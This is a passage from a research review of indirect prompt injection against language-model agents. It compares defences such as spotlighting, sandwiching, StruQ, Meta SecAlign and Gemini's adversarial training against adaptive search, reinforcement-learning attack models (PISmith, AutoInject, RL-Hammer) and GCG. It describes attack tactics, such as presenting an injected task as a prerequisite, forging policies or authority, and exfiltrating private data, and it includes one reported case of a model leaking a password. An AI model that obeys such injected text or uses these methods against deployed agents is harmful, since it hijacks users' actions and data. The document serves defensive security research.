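| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

Nasr and colleagues report that the ASR against spotlighting and sandwiching rises from as low as 1% to above 95%. This is a little misleading because the 1% comes from spotlighting on top of Meta SecAlign, a model that already resisted the handwritten attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and ordinary Llama, spotlighting let the handwritten attack through 28% of the time, so it gave little protection even before anyone adapted the attack.

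The figure of 95% doesn't apply to GPT-5 Mini either. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on that model from 75% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that prompt-based defences make a model no more robust. The 28-point difference over 80 cases is probably not just luck, although the search ran only once on each case and results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues predict, plausibly, that a larger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

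The result for Meta SecAlign is clearer. Its developers had reported an ASR of about 2% on the full benchmark, but the search reached 96% on the 80 cases. The training slowed the search. The median successful search took 37 queries, compared with 14 on the Llama model that Meta SecAlign was fine-tuned from. But 23 extra queries are little extra work for an attacker. Adding spotlighting or sandwiching to Meta SecAlign left the median at 37.

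These comparisons set one attempt with a handwritten text against up to 800 attempts with changing texts. The success rate would probably rise somewhat even if the search made no use of earlier results, and 800 queries is a lot for an attacker whom the provider might notice and block. However, most of the successful searches needed far fewer. The median, which excludes failed searches, was between 14 and 37 queries with the two prompt defences on every model except GPT-5 Mini, where it was 38 with sandwiching and about 74 with spotlighting.

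A case also counts as broken as soon as a text works once. A model can answer the same text differently each time, so the ASR here measures how often an attacker can find a text that works once, not how often that text would work again.

### StruQ

Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ differently, using reinforcement learning that also updated the weights of the model that wrote the injections. They followed the original "Hacked" test and let the attacker put text in front of the data. The attack succeeded in every case they tested.

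This attacker had more help than the one in the search. It received a score based on the probability that the defended model assigned to the target phrase, and it could read the methods section of the StruQ paper. In most attempts, it wrote text that imitated a system prompt. StruQ's filter lets such text through because it contains no reserved tokens. StruQ had tested nine handwritten imitations of its delimiters. They almost never worked, but nine was too few to represent what an attacker could write.

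In a version of the test where the attacker could choose both the target phrase and the surrounding text, it also learned to get high scores by repeating a string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so these scores did not measure how well StruQ worked. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure the successes they reported were genuine.

### What the successful texts had in common

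Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's task. If the user asks who is attending a meeting, for example, the attacker might write in the calendar entry that the list is incomplete or locked, and that the assistant has to carry out the injected task to get the full version. Other texts took the form of an office policy, a system log or a note from the organiser. The search also covered different languages, encodings and file formats, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was new to the literature.

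A tag doesn't address the prerequisite trick because the trick doesn't depend on hiding where the text came from. The model can correctly identify a sentence as part of a calendar entry and still treat it as true. This is often the right behavior. For example, if a booking site returns a message saying that dates must be in another format, a useful agent changes the format and tries again. Whether the agent should take a step depends on whether the claim is true and whether the user would want the step taken, and a tag contains no information about either.

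A model could in theory refuse every instruction between the tags, however reasonable it sounded, if it recognised each one as an instruction. A statement about how a calendar works doesn't look much like one. Sandwiching has a similar gap, because it reminds the model of the user's task and the injected text is presented as help with that task.

Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with prompt-based defences and on the same models without them. So attackers didn't seem to need a special technique for tags, such as forging the closing delimiter. An injection that gave the model a good enough reason to act worked in both cases.

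### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges combined a user task and an injected task from AgentDojo with a model and, in some challenges, a defence. Participants entered an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and found out at once whether they had succeeded. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful text on each challenge won $200.

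This is more feedback than most real attackers would get. But participants saw only a pseudonym for the model and weren't told that a defence might be in place. By Kerckhoffs's standard they knew too little, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defence.

Participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. People could therefore get past both defences, but the totals can't establish which is weaker. The contest tested each defence on one pair of tasks, from the Slack environment for spotlighting and the office workspace for sandwiching. The totals also depend on how many people tried each challenge and how often. Shorter texts earned more points, which gave participants a reason to keep trimming and resubmitting a working injection, so one idea could account for many successes.

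The success rates per submission are more useful because each challenge with a defence had a matching challenge without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. On Grok 4, 10.9% succeeded without it and 2.7% with it. The rate was higher with spotlighting in four of the six model settings, and higher with sandwiching in three of six. There is no sign of consistent protection, but these results aren't enough to conclude that the defences help attackers. People chose their own challenges, and some may have worked out an injection on one challenge and reused it on the matching one. The choice of model mattered much more, and the rate for GPT-5 Mini stayed below 1% with and without either defence.

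Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. These covered all the defences they had tested on AgentDojo, including some that aren't separators. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, so people collectively scored 100%, compared with 69% for the search.

Hundreds of people attempted some of these scenarios, while the search had one run at each. Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, and the gap then nearly disappears. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them scored 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two scored lower than the search. The contest is therefore good evidence that a crowd finds weaknesses that a single automated run misses, but not that a typical skilled attacker does better than the search.

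### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) set attackers a harder task than Nasr and colleagues did. Google's researchers searched for a single text that would work on many conversations the attacker had never seen, whereas the search in Nasr and colleagues' tests could tailor a text to each case. Half of the Gemini paper's fourteen authors later worked on the Nasr study, so the two are not fully independent.

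The tests used invented conversations in which the user had revealed something private, such as a passport number. In the scenario used to compare defences, the user asks Gemini to summarise a calendar invitation written by the attacker. The invitation's text is meant to make Gemini copy the passport number into the event description, where the attacker can read it. The attack counts as successful only if Gemini makes the right tool call with the right number.

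Google's team developed the texts on one set of conversations and tested them on 500 others, using three methods:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the attacker's tool call.
- Beam search adds random tokens to the end of a text and keeps those that raise this probability.
- TAP, the tree-based method that the StruQ team had also used, sees only Gemini's output. Google's version scored each attempt by counting how many characters separated the output from the desired tool call.

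The researchers ran each method on Gemini 2.0 twice. In one run, they developed the texts with spotlighting off and then tested them with it on. In the other, spotlighting was on throughout.

| Attack | No defence | Spotlighting, text developed without it | Spotlighting, text developed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 96.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam search | 98.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| TAP | 100% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

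Spotlighting looks quite effective in the middle column, at least against the first two methods, but most of this protection disappeared when the attacker could practise on the defended model. The best adaptive texts took between about 1,100 and 25,000 queries to develop, and for each of the three methods this was fewer than the best non-adaptive text took. The figures in both columns slightly overstate the attacker's success because the researchers reported whichever text did best on the test conversations.

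They had earlier tested spotlighting on Gemini 1.5 Flash in a similar email scenario, where attack texts developed without the defence in place succeeded at most 3% of the time. A team relying on that result would have greatly underestimated how often attacks succeed against the next version of the model.

Across eight defences and three attack methods, adapting the attack to the defence made it less successful in 8 of 24 combinations. Against a defence that has another model paraphrase the untrusted text, for example, the actor-critic attack's success rate fell from 53.0% to 31.2%. Google's researchers suspect that some defences make the score that guides the search unreliable, so the search misses texts that would still work. If so, a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is secure. The researchers recommend testing with texts from both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks.

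One prompt-only defence held up much better. The researchers placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling Gemini not to reveal the user's private information, and the best adaptive attack succeeded only 10.8% of the time. Unlike spotlighting, the warning prohibits the specific action the attacker wants, whatever reason the injected text gives. But it only works when the developer can predict the attacker's goal, and it could interfere when a user wants to share a passport number with an airline. The researchers also think it probably overfits to their simple scenarios.

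### Gemini after adversarial training

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. Its researchers used their automated attacks to generate many thousands of successful injections in varied conversations, and paired each with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. The aim is similar to that of SecAlign's training, but the injections came from attacks on Gemini itself rather than from simple templates.

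When they tried injections developed against Gemini 2.0 on the new model, the ASR fell from 92% to 18%. They then ran the attacks afresh against Gemini 2.5:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

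The ASR fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 47 percentage points, so the training seems to have helped where tags had not. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old injections.

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP did so much better with the calendar. It's hard to be sure, because there was only one tool of each kind and beam search shows no such pattern. Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The researchers think the extra capability may have made it easier to attack with natural language, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following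 the attacker's. The same three methods helped generate the training data and were then used to test the result, so it's unknown how the model would do against a quite different method.

### Attackers that learn from earlier replies

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference, measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the defender's earlier replies. It tested ordinary models with ordinary prompts rather than separators, but the models were newer than most of those above. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, such as assessing a supplier or reviewing a paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the previous ones. The defender started afresh each round, as an email assistant might with each new message.

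In the first round, the attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4, and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The abstract by Jain and colleagues on the conference website gives a slightly higher range, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

These figures alone don't prove that the attackers learned anything. An attacker making 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, close to Gemini's 16.8%. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, in which only some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Both groups had 15 attempts. The attackers with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and those without it succeeded in none. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

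The size of the gap between the first and fifteenth rounds is less informative. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development to favour ones where attacks succeed over several rounds, which built part of the gap into the benchmark. Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario also had only five runs.

They also replayed the exact texts from 62 successful attacks. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the same model and 12% of the time against a different one, so an attacker who practises on a different model usually loses most of the benefit. However, texts that had worked against GPT-5.4 also worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays.

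Jain and colleagues came close to testing a tag's explanation without the tag. They added a paragraph to the defender's prompt warning that later additions to a document might be injected and telling the model to trust the earlier part if the two disagreed. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270.

More than half of that improvement came from two scenarios where the attacker forged something. In one, the attacker's text falsely claimed that a paper's review scores had changed, and successful attacks fell from 13 to 0 out of 45. In the other, the text claimed a game master's authority to get free goods from a merchant in a game, and successful attacks fell from 10 to 0 out of 45. The paragraph made no difference in a third scenario, where the attacker tried to get a coding assistant to reveal a previous user's password, and 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both before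 and after. The password attack doesn't need the model to trust a forged claim. In one run, Opus refused a direct request for the password but then included it when explaining how to encode a connection string.

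## Black-box tests with attack models trained by reinforcement learning

A search like the one Nasr and colleagues ran starts from scratch on every new case. An attacker can instead train a language model to write injections. Its weights retain what worked over thousands of attempts, so it can write injections for cases it has never seen. The attacker needs the attack model's weights but can treat the defended model as a black box.

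### How GRPO trains an attack model

The studies below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that became popular for training models on mathematics. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, apply it to prompt injection as follows. Suppose a user asks a question about a web page, and the attacker wants the answer to be a fake server error. The attack model reads the question, the page and the attacker's goal, and writes a group of 15 injections. The attacker puts each one into a copy of the page, sends it to the defended model and looks at the answer. An injection scores 1 if the answer does what the attacker wanted, and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then gives each injection an "advantage":

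A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the score of injection *i*, r̄ is the average score of the group, σ is the standard deviation of those scores, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on the size of each update stops a single group from changing the model too much.

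If one injection out of 15 works, the average reward is 1/15, or about 0.067, and the standard deviation is about 0.249. The successful injection gets an advantage of (1 − 0.067) / 0.249, or about 3.74, and each of the 14 failures gets about −0.27. If eight of the 15 had worked, each success would get an advantage of only about 0.94. So GRPO already gives more weight to a success when successes are rare.

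If no injection works, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from 15 queries.

GRPO needs no gradients or output probabilities from the target. It also doesn't require training another model to estimate how well each attempt should do, as an older approach does. Nasr and colleagues used GRPO for their attack on StruQ. They ran 32 sessions per case, and the attack model could revise its text after each response.

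### When almost every attempt fails

A strong defence leaves this method with very few successes to learn from, a problem called reward sparsity. If each injection has a 1% chance of working, only about 14% of groups contain a success. At 0.1%, only 1.5% do. PISmith trains on 100 examples ten times each, which produces 1,000 groups, so an attack model whose success rate stayed at 0.1% would learn something from about 15 of them. Someone training a model on mathematics can start with easy problems, but an attacker can't weaken the defence for the early stages of training.

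The rare successes can also reduce the variety of attacks. GRPO makes the wording that worked more likely, so the next group contains more injections like it and fewer new ideas. Researchers track this variety with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and close to zero when it nearly always picks the same one. If entropy collapses early, the attack model keeps writing near-copies of one text, and training stalls before the model finds an injection that works widely.

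In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains an attack model against an undefended model and a defended one together. An injection that fools only the undefended model earns a partial reward, so the attack model can learn before it first beats the defence. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) used RL-Hammer to test a newer defence, and weighted success against the defended model three times as heavily as success against the weaker one. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), Wen and colleagues also studied extra rewards for injections that differ from one another in wording or embedding.

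Yin and colleagues object that the additional model doubles the number of training queries. They also suspect that what works on an undefended model poorly predicts what works on a strongly defended one. PISmith therefore trains only against the defended model and changes GRPO itself.

PISmith adds a bonus to GRPO that rewards the attack model for keeping its entropy high. The bonus applies only when entropy is below a cap, because otherwise the model could earn it by writing gibberish. It is ten times as large when no injections succeed as when at least half do. PISmith also drops GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because a general-purpose model is a poor guide to writing injections.

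The other change multiplies the advantage of each successful injection by

γ = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5

whenever the average score is below 0.5. With one success in 15, γ is about 4.5, so the success has an advantage of about 16.7 instead of 3.74, while each failure stays at −0.27. Yin and colleagues reason that a failure rules out only one wording, while a success reveals a weakness. Once half of the injections work, γ is 1 and training continues as in ordinary GRPO.

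### PISmith against Meta SecAlign

The attack model in the main test was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Yin and colleagues trained it against the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model on 100 examples from one question-answering benchmark. They then tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which were new to it. The benchmarks covered question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, and tasks with long documents. The injected tasks were more varied than "Print exactly Hacked!" and included adding a link to the answer, praising a product, claiming that the user's subscription had expired, and imitating a server failure.

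For each of the 1,700 test cases, the trained attack models wrote ten injections. ASR@10 is the share of cases in which at least one worked, and ASR@1 is the average success rate of a single injection. The table also includes three search methods: TAP, which the StruQ and Gemini studies also used; PAIR, which revises injections in a conversation with the target; and "Strategy", which rewrites them using a library of known tricks.

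| Attack | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | Queries to the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best handwritten | 7% | – | – |
| TAP | 11% | – | 82,110 |
| PAIR | 16% | – | 74,460 |
| Strategy | 21% | – | 194,140 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% | 13% | 32,000 |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% | 47,000 (both targets) |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% | 32,000 |

PISmith's advantage over RL-Hammer was largest on a benchmark of long documents where the user asks for only the answer. PISmith's ASR@1 there was 61%, compared with 1% for RL-Hammer.

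RL-Hammer's two averages also suggest that it learned a narrow range of attacks. It succeeded on 48% of single attempts but broke only 70% of cases within ten tries, whereas independent attempts at that rate would have broken almost every case. On one benchmark of retrieved documents, its ASR@1 was 44% and ASR@10 only 54%, so the ten injections for a given case usually all worked or all failed. Differences in difficulty between cases could produce the same pattern.

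Part of the gap may come from the training schedule. The comparison gave RL-Hammer 150 attempts per training example against the defended model. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), RL-Hammer's released configuration uses 640 attempts and a larger attack model.

The attack models had useful hints. Their instructions were to present the injected task as a new official step in the user's task, which is close to the prerequisite trick that Nasr and colleagues often saw. They could also read the user's question, which someone planting text on a web page would usually have to guess. But ordinary GRPO had the same hints and reached an ASR@1 of only 5%, so PISmith's success depended on its training.

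Removing either change to GRPO lowered ASR@1, to 9% without the entropy bonus and to 57% without the extra weight on successes. Yin and colleagues also tried EPO, which other researchers had developed to preserve entropy when training agents. It reached 50%, about the same as RL-Hammer. DAPO reached only 14% because it discards groups whose scores are all the same, and against a strong defence, every attack fails in nearly all the early groups.

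The method is sensitive to its settings. Raising the maximum weight on successes from 5 to 10 reduced ASR@1 from 87% to 20%. The settings that reached 87% also worked on the other benchmarks without adjustment, but a defender who tested with a weight of 10 would have thought Meta SecAlign much more robust than it is.

### Sandwiching, warnings and agents

Yin and colleagues tested two other prompt-based defences, this time with Qwen3-4B as both attacker and target. Sandwiching reduced PISmith's ASR@1 from 92% to 91%, and a warning to ignore instructions in the data left it at 92%. With either defence, at least one of ten injections worked in 99% of cases. The defences had almost no effect on ordinary tasks. The model completed 74% of them without a defence, 74% with sandwiching and 73% with the warning.

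Yin and colleagues conclude that no defence they tested both preserves utility and resists adaptive attacks. They base this on a comparison of prompt-based defences and filters. The two filters that reduced PISmith's success the most, to about 50%, also reduced task completion to 63% and 55%. The comparison doesn't include tags, spotlighting or Meta SecAlign, although Yin and colleagues did leave the 8B Meta SecAlign model out of their AgentDojo tests because it completed too few agent tasks.

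InjecAgent is a simpler benchmark that tests whether an agent makes the attacker's tool call after reading a single tool output. On this benchmark, PISmith's ASR@1 was 99% and RL-Hammer's was 98%, so RL-Hammer can also break this defence when the task is easier. Against GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained with the instruction hierarchy, PISmith's rate was 99% and RL-Hammer's was 94%.

AgentDojo is harder because the agent must choose the right tool and fill in details such as the recipient and the amount. PISmith trained on part of the office workspace and then attacked the whole benchmark. It reached an ASR@1 of 62% and an ASR@10 of 78% on GPT-4o mini, compared with 24% and 38% on GPT-5 nano. When Yin and colleagues added training tasks from another agent benchmark, the GPT-5 nano figures rose to 52% and 75%. The original result on GPT-5 nano therefore reflected limited training data as well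 as the model's resistance.

### AutoInject against the 70B model

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduced AutoInject, which trains an attack model on one pair of tasks at a time. The attack model has only 1.5 billion parameters and writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which AutoInject adds to a fixed handwritten injection. The model writes suffixes in groups of eight, with a limit of 260 queries per task pair.

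AutoInject deals with reward sparsity by asking another model, GPT-4o mini, whether each new suffix looks more effective than the best one so far. It uses the probability of a "yes" as a score between 0 and 1, so two suffixes that both fail can still get different rewards. The full reward is

R = 0.7 × attack success + 0.3 × user's task completed + w × comparison score

The weight w falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the attack uses up its queries. If two failed suffixes have comparison scores of 0.6 and 0.3 early in training, when w is 0.8, their rewards differ by 0.24, and GRPO can learn from the difference. GPT-4o mini compares the suffixes without access to the target's responses, so its scores are only guesses. Still, the comparison seems to help against harder targets. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing it reduced the ASR from 36.6% to 25.0% on GPT-5 nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% on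 GPT-4.1 nano.

AutoInject succeeded against the 70B version of Meta SecAlign in 7 of 32 cases, or 21.9%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 11% to 39%. Five of AgentDojo's six handwritten attacks never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded once. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr picked what they considered the hardest tasks in each environment. The model completed only 37.5% of the user tasks without an attack, so it may sometimes have failed at the attacker's task for the same reasons it failed at the user's.

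Chen, Zhang and Tramèr report that the attack did not harm the user's task, which the agent still completed 39.3% of the time. The scoring favours the attack, because a user task counts as completed if it succeeded alongside the injected task in any of the attempts. This rule probably helps explain why GPT-5 nano appears to do better under attack, completing 90% of user tasks compared with 80% without an attack. The researchers attribute the improvement to the reward for completing the user's task.

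### Why search did so much better elsewhere

Search looks weak in these studies, yet the search by Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases.

| Attack | Meta SecAlign version | Model writing the injections | Queries per case | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 800 | 96% |
| AutoInject | 70B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Up to 260 | 22% |
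| Strategy search, tested by Yin and colleagues | 8B | Qwen3, 4B | 114 on average | 21% |
| PISmith | 8B | Qwen3, 4B, trained | 10, after 15,000 in training | 87% |

The main reason is probably Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability more than the size of the query budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable than a model with 1.5 or 4 billion parameters, and the median successful search against the 70B model took 37 queries, well within the other budgets.

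Chen, Zhang and Tramèr came close to testing this. They wrote their own version of the search because Nasr and colleagues hadn't released their code, and ran it with the same small attack model and 260 queries as AutoInject, but without access to the target's output. On two open models with 4 billion parameters, the search did about as well as AutoInject. On GPT-5 nano, it succeeded in 13.9% of banking cases, compared with AutoInject's 36.6%. So training seems to help a small attack model against a difficult target. The test can't show whether a small trained model beats a search with a much stronger one, and Chen, Zhang and Tramèr accept that Gemini 2.5 Pro probably contributed to the original results. They didn't try their version on Meta SecAlign.

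Ma and colleagues found that search outperformed trained attack models when the search used a stronger model. AutoDojo uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to revise injections over six rounds, and its only feedback is the number of cases in which each injection succeeds. Against an undefended GPT-4o mini agent, it succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier attacks, which included RL-Hammer and PISmith. All the attacks had the same query budget, but six rounds of queries are very few for training a model. Ma and colleagues therefore trained RL-Hammer and PISmith on their published schedules. Both improved, PISmith substantially, but AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight defences. AutoDojo had an advantage because its search starts with injections from other attacks, including RL-Hammer. The tests covered spotlighting and a warning, but no fine-tuned separator.

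Even in the PISmith study, search worked well against weaker defences. The Strategy method succeeded 97% of the time against sandwiching and 98% against the warning, slightly above PISmith's ASR@1. Its success rate was low only against Meta SecAlign. Most plausibly, Meta SecAlign's training stops a small model from finding a working injection by trial and error, but doesn't stop a more capable model or a small model that has trained against it.

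Attack success rates also depend on which tasks are tested. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user leaves open. On undefended GPT-4o mini, the standard handwritten attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the model to follow the instructions in a document, such as a to-do list, and 43.3% when the user specified everything. Only 24 of the 389 cases were of the first kind, but the gap is large enough that two selections of tasks from the same benchmark could give quite different results.

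The scoring also differs, because Nasr and colleagues counted a case as broken if any text worked once during the search, while Yin and colleagues report only ASR@1 for their search methods.

### What transfers, and what it costs

PISmith transfers well to new tasks when the target stays the same. Training on 100 questions gave an average ASR@1 of 87%. Adding 200 examples from two other benchmarks raised it to 99%, but the test also included those two benchmarks.

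The attacks transfer much less reliably to other models. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr trained AutoInject and RL-Hammer on GPT-5 nano, then tested the resulting attacks on other models with the same attacker goal. AutoInject's suffixes succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 7.9% on GPT-4.1 nano and under 3% on two Gemini models. RL-Hammer succeeded 22.9% of the time on GPT-4o mini and under 5% on the others. In a separate test with eight pairs of tasks from across AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 1.7% in the first test. This large difference suggests that the results depend heavily on which few tasks the test includes.

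RL-Hammer was probably also undertrained in this comparison. It had 3,900 queries for 114 tasks, or about 34 per task, compared with 640 in its released configuration.

A few of AutoInject's suffixes worked on many tasks without further training. The best was a nearly meaningless string that succeeded in 70 of 949 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 on GPT-4o mini and 2 on GPT-5 nano. Its success rate on Gemini was about 7%, compared with 23.6% for AgentDojo's best handwritten attack. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr suspect that the string came from examples in the attack model's instructions.

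PISmith needs 15,000 training queries before its first real attack and ten per case after that, while PAIR needs about 44 per case and no training. PISmith therefore uses fewer queries in total only if the attacker has more than about 440 cases. An attacker can run 15,000 queries unnoticed against a downloaded copy of Meta SecAlign, but a company might notice that many attempts against its own product.

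PISmith's results on the 13 benchmarks also depend on GPT-4o mini to judge whether an attack succeeded. Its lenient instructions tell it to accept an answer that follows the main intent of the injected task. An attack model trained on these verdicts could learn to produce answers that satisfy the judge without carrying out the task. Yin and colleagues had two people check 200 answers, and the two agreed with the judge on 196. In the other four, the judge had accepted an answer that only partly or ambiguously did what the attacker wanted. Errors at that rate would inflate the ASR by about two percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer.

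## White-box tests with gradient-guided token search

An attack model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from the defended model's outputs. An attacker who has the weights can also compute gradients and use them to choose which changes to the injected text to try. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign all have public weights, so anyone can attack them this way. The usual method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which the developers of all three defences used in their tests.

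### How GCG works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as a jailbreak. The attack adds a string of 20 tokens to a forbidden request and keeps changing the string until the model begins its answer by agreeing. In a prompt injection, the attacker adds the string to the injected instruction and chooses a different target output, such as the word "Hacked" or the opening of a tool call. The finished string usually looks like gibberish.

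GCG measures progress with a loss:

loss = −log p(target | prompt)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the whole target, given a prompt that contains the string. The loss is about 13.8 if the probability of "Hacked" is one in a million, 6.9 if it is one in a thousand, and 0.69 if it is one half. When the target has several tokens, the loss is the sum of their individual losses.

The loss is hard to reduce because an attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could change the brightness of a pixel. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens. Even the single-token changes to one string number 640,000, too many to test at every step. GCG tests 512 of them per step:

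1. It computes the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions, uses it to estimate the effect of every possible replacement token, and shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
2. The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 substitutions in total. GCG picks 512 of these at random.
3. It runs the model on each of the 512 resulting strings and calculates the exact loss.
4. It keeps the string with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

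The estimate in the first step is

estimated change in loss = (b − a) · g

where a is the embedding of the current token, b is the embedding of the possible replacement, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with a = (1, 0) and g = (2, −1). A replacement with the embedding (0, 1) would have an estimated effect of (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3, so it looks promising. A replacement with the embedding (2, 1) would have an estimated effect of +1 and probably wouldn't make the shortlist.

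One pass through the model provides the gradients for all these estimates. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The token with the best estimate may even increase the loss, so GCG calculates the exact loss before choosing.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps of 512 evaluations each, for a total of 256,000, the same number that the StruQ team reported per case. That is far more than the 800 queries in the search by Nasr and colleagues, but the attacker can run these evaluations on a private copy of the model.

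GCG is greedy because it takes the best substitution in its sample at each step without considering combinations of changes, so it can get stuck on a string that no single substitution improves. Random sampling helps a little, and the published algorithm can also move off such a string because it accepts the best candidate even when it is worse than the current string. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same case can end differently.

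Small differences between search methods can greatly affect the results. AutoPrompt, an older method, follows almost the same steps as GCG but chooses one token position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues used both methods to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output exact strings. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt succeeded 3% of the time and GCG 57%, so testing with AutoPrompt alone would have made the model seem almost immune.

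### Tags and sandwiching

Basic GCG fits a string to one prompt, but someone who plants text on a web page rarely knows what the user will ask. In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore searched for universal injections, meant to work with instructions and data the attacker hasn't seen. (A different team developed OpenPromptInjection.) They summed the loss over five training examples and allowed a longer string of 150 tokens. They also used momentum, which adds gradients from earlier steps to the current one so that a single unusual gradient has less influence.

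The tests targeted Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model from 2023, using 1,400 examples from seven language tasks. When the attacker wanted a fixed response, such as a fake warning, the optimised injections succeeded 81% of the time on average, but only 36% when the user had asked for a summary. When the response also had to be relevant to the user's request, they succeeded about 35% of the time on average. Three handwritten attacks never succeeded.

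Liu and colleagues then added five defences, including triple quotation marks around the data and sandwiching, and tested only the attacks with a fixed response. Injections developed without a defence lost 32% of their effectiveness on average. When the search took the defences into account, the injections recovered to 85% of their original effectiveness. If both figures are relative to the original 81%, the ASR fell to about 55% and rose to about 69%.

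These averages don't isolate the effect of tags. Two of the five defences paraphrase the data or split its tokens differently, which can damage an optimised string directly. Those two probably account for much of the initial drop. Liu and colleagues report that tags, sandwiching and a warning consistently failed even against the injections developed without these defences.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Findings of NAACL, 2025), targeted tool calls rather than text responses. They attacked eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, the benchmark in which an agent reads a single tool output. In half of the cases, the attacker wanted the agent to take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment, and in the other half to retrieve private data and send it to the attacker.

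The tests of tags and sandwiching used an agent built from Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. The tags were triple quotation marks around the tool's output. The agent wrote a thought before each action, so the attack used GCG to find a 20-token suffix that made the agent begin its response with a thought about using the attacker's tool. Finding each suffix took about 30 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

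Without a defence, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time. Tags were among the defences that reduced this least, while sandwiching was the most effective of the prompt-based defences. Sandwiching looked stronger partly because invalid outputs, such as repetitive text, counted as failed attacks, but it remained the best when Zhan and colleagues excluded them. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defences.

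A success rate just above 50% would not be impressive, since ordinary injections did slightly better on the undefended agent. The averages across all eight defences are more informative:

| Attacker's goal, Vicuna-7B agent | No defence | Defences, ordinary injection | Defences, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62% | 39% | 90% |
| Data stealing | 50% | 33% | 68% |

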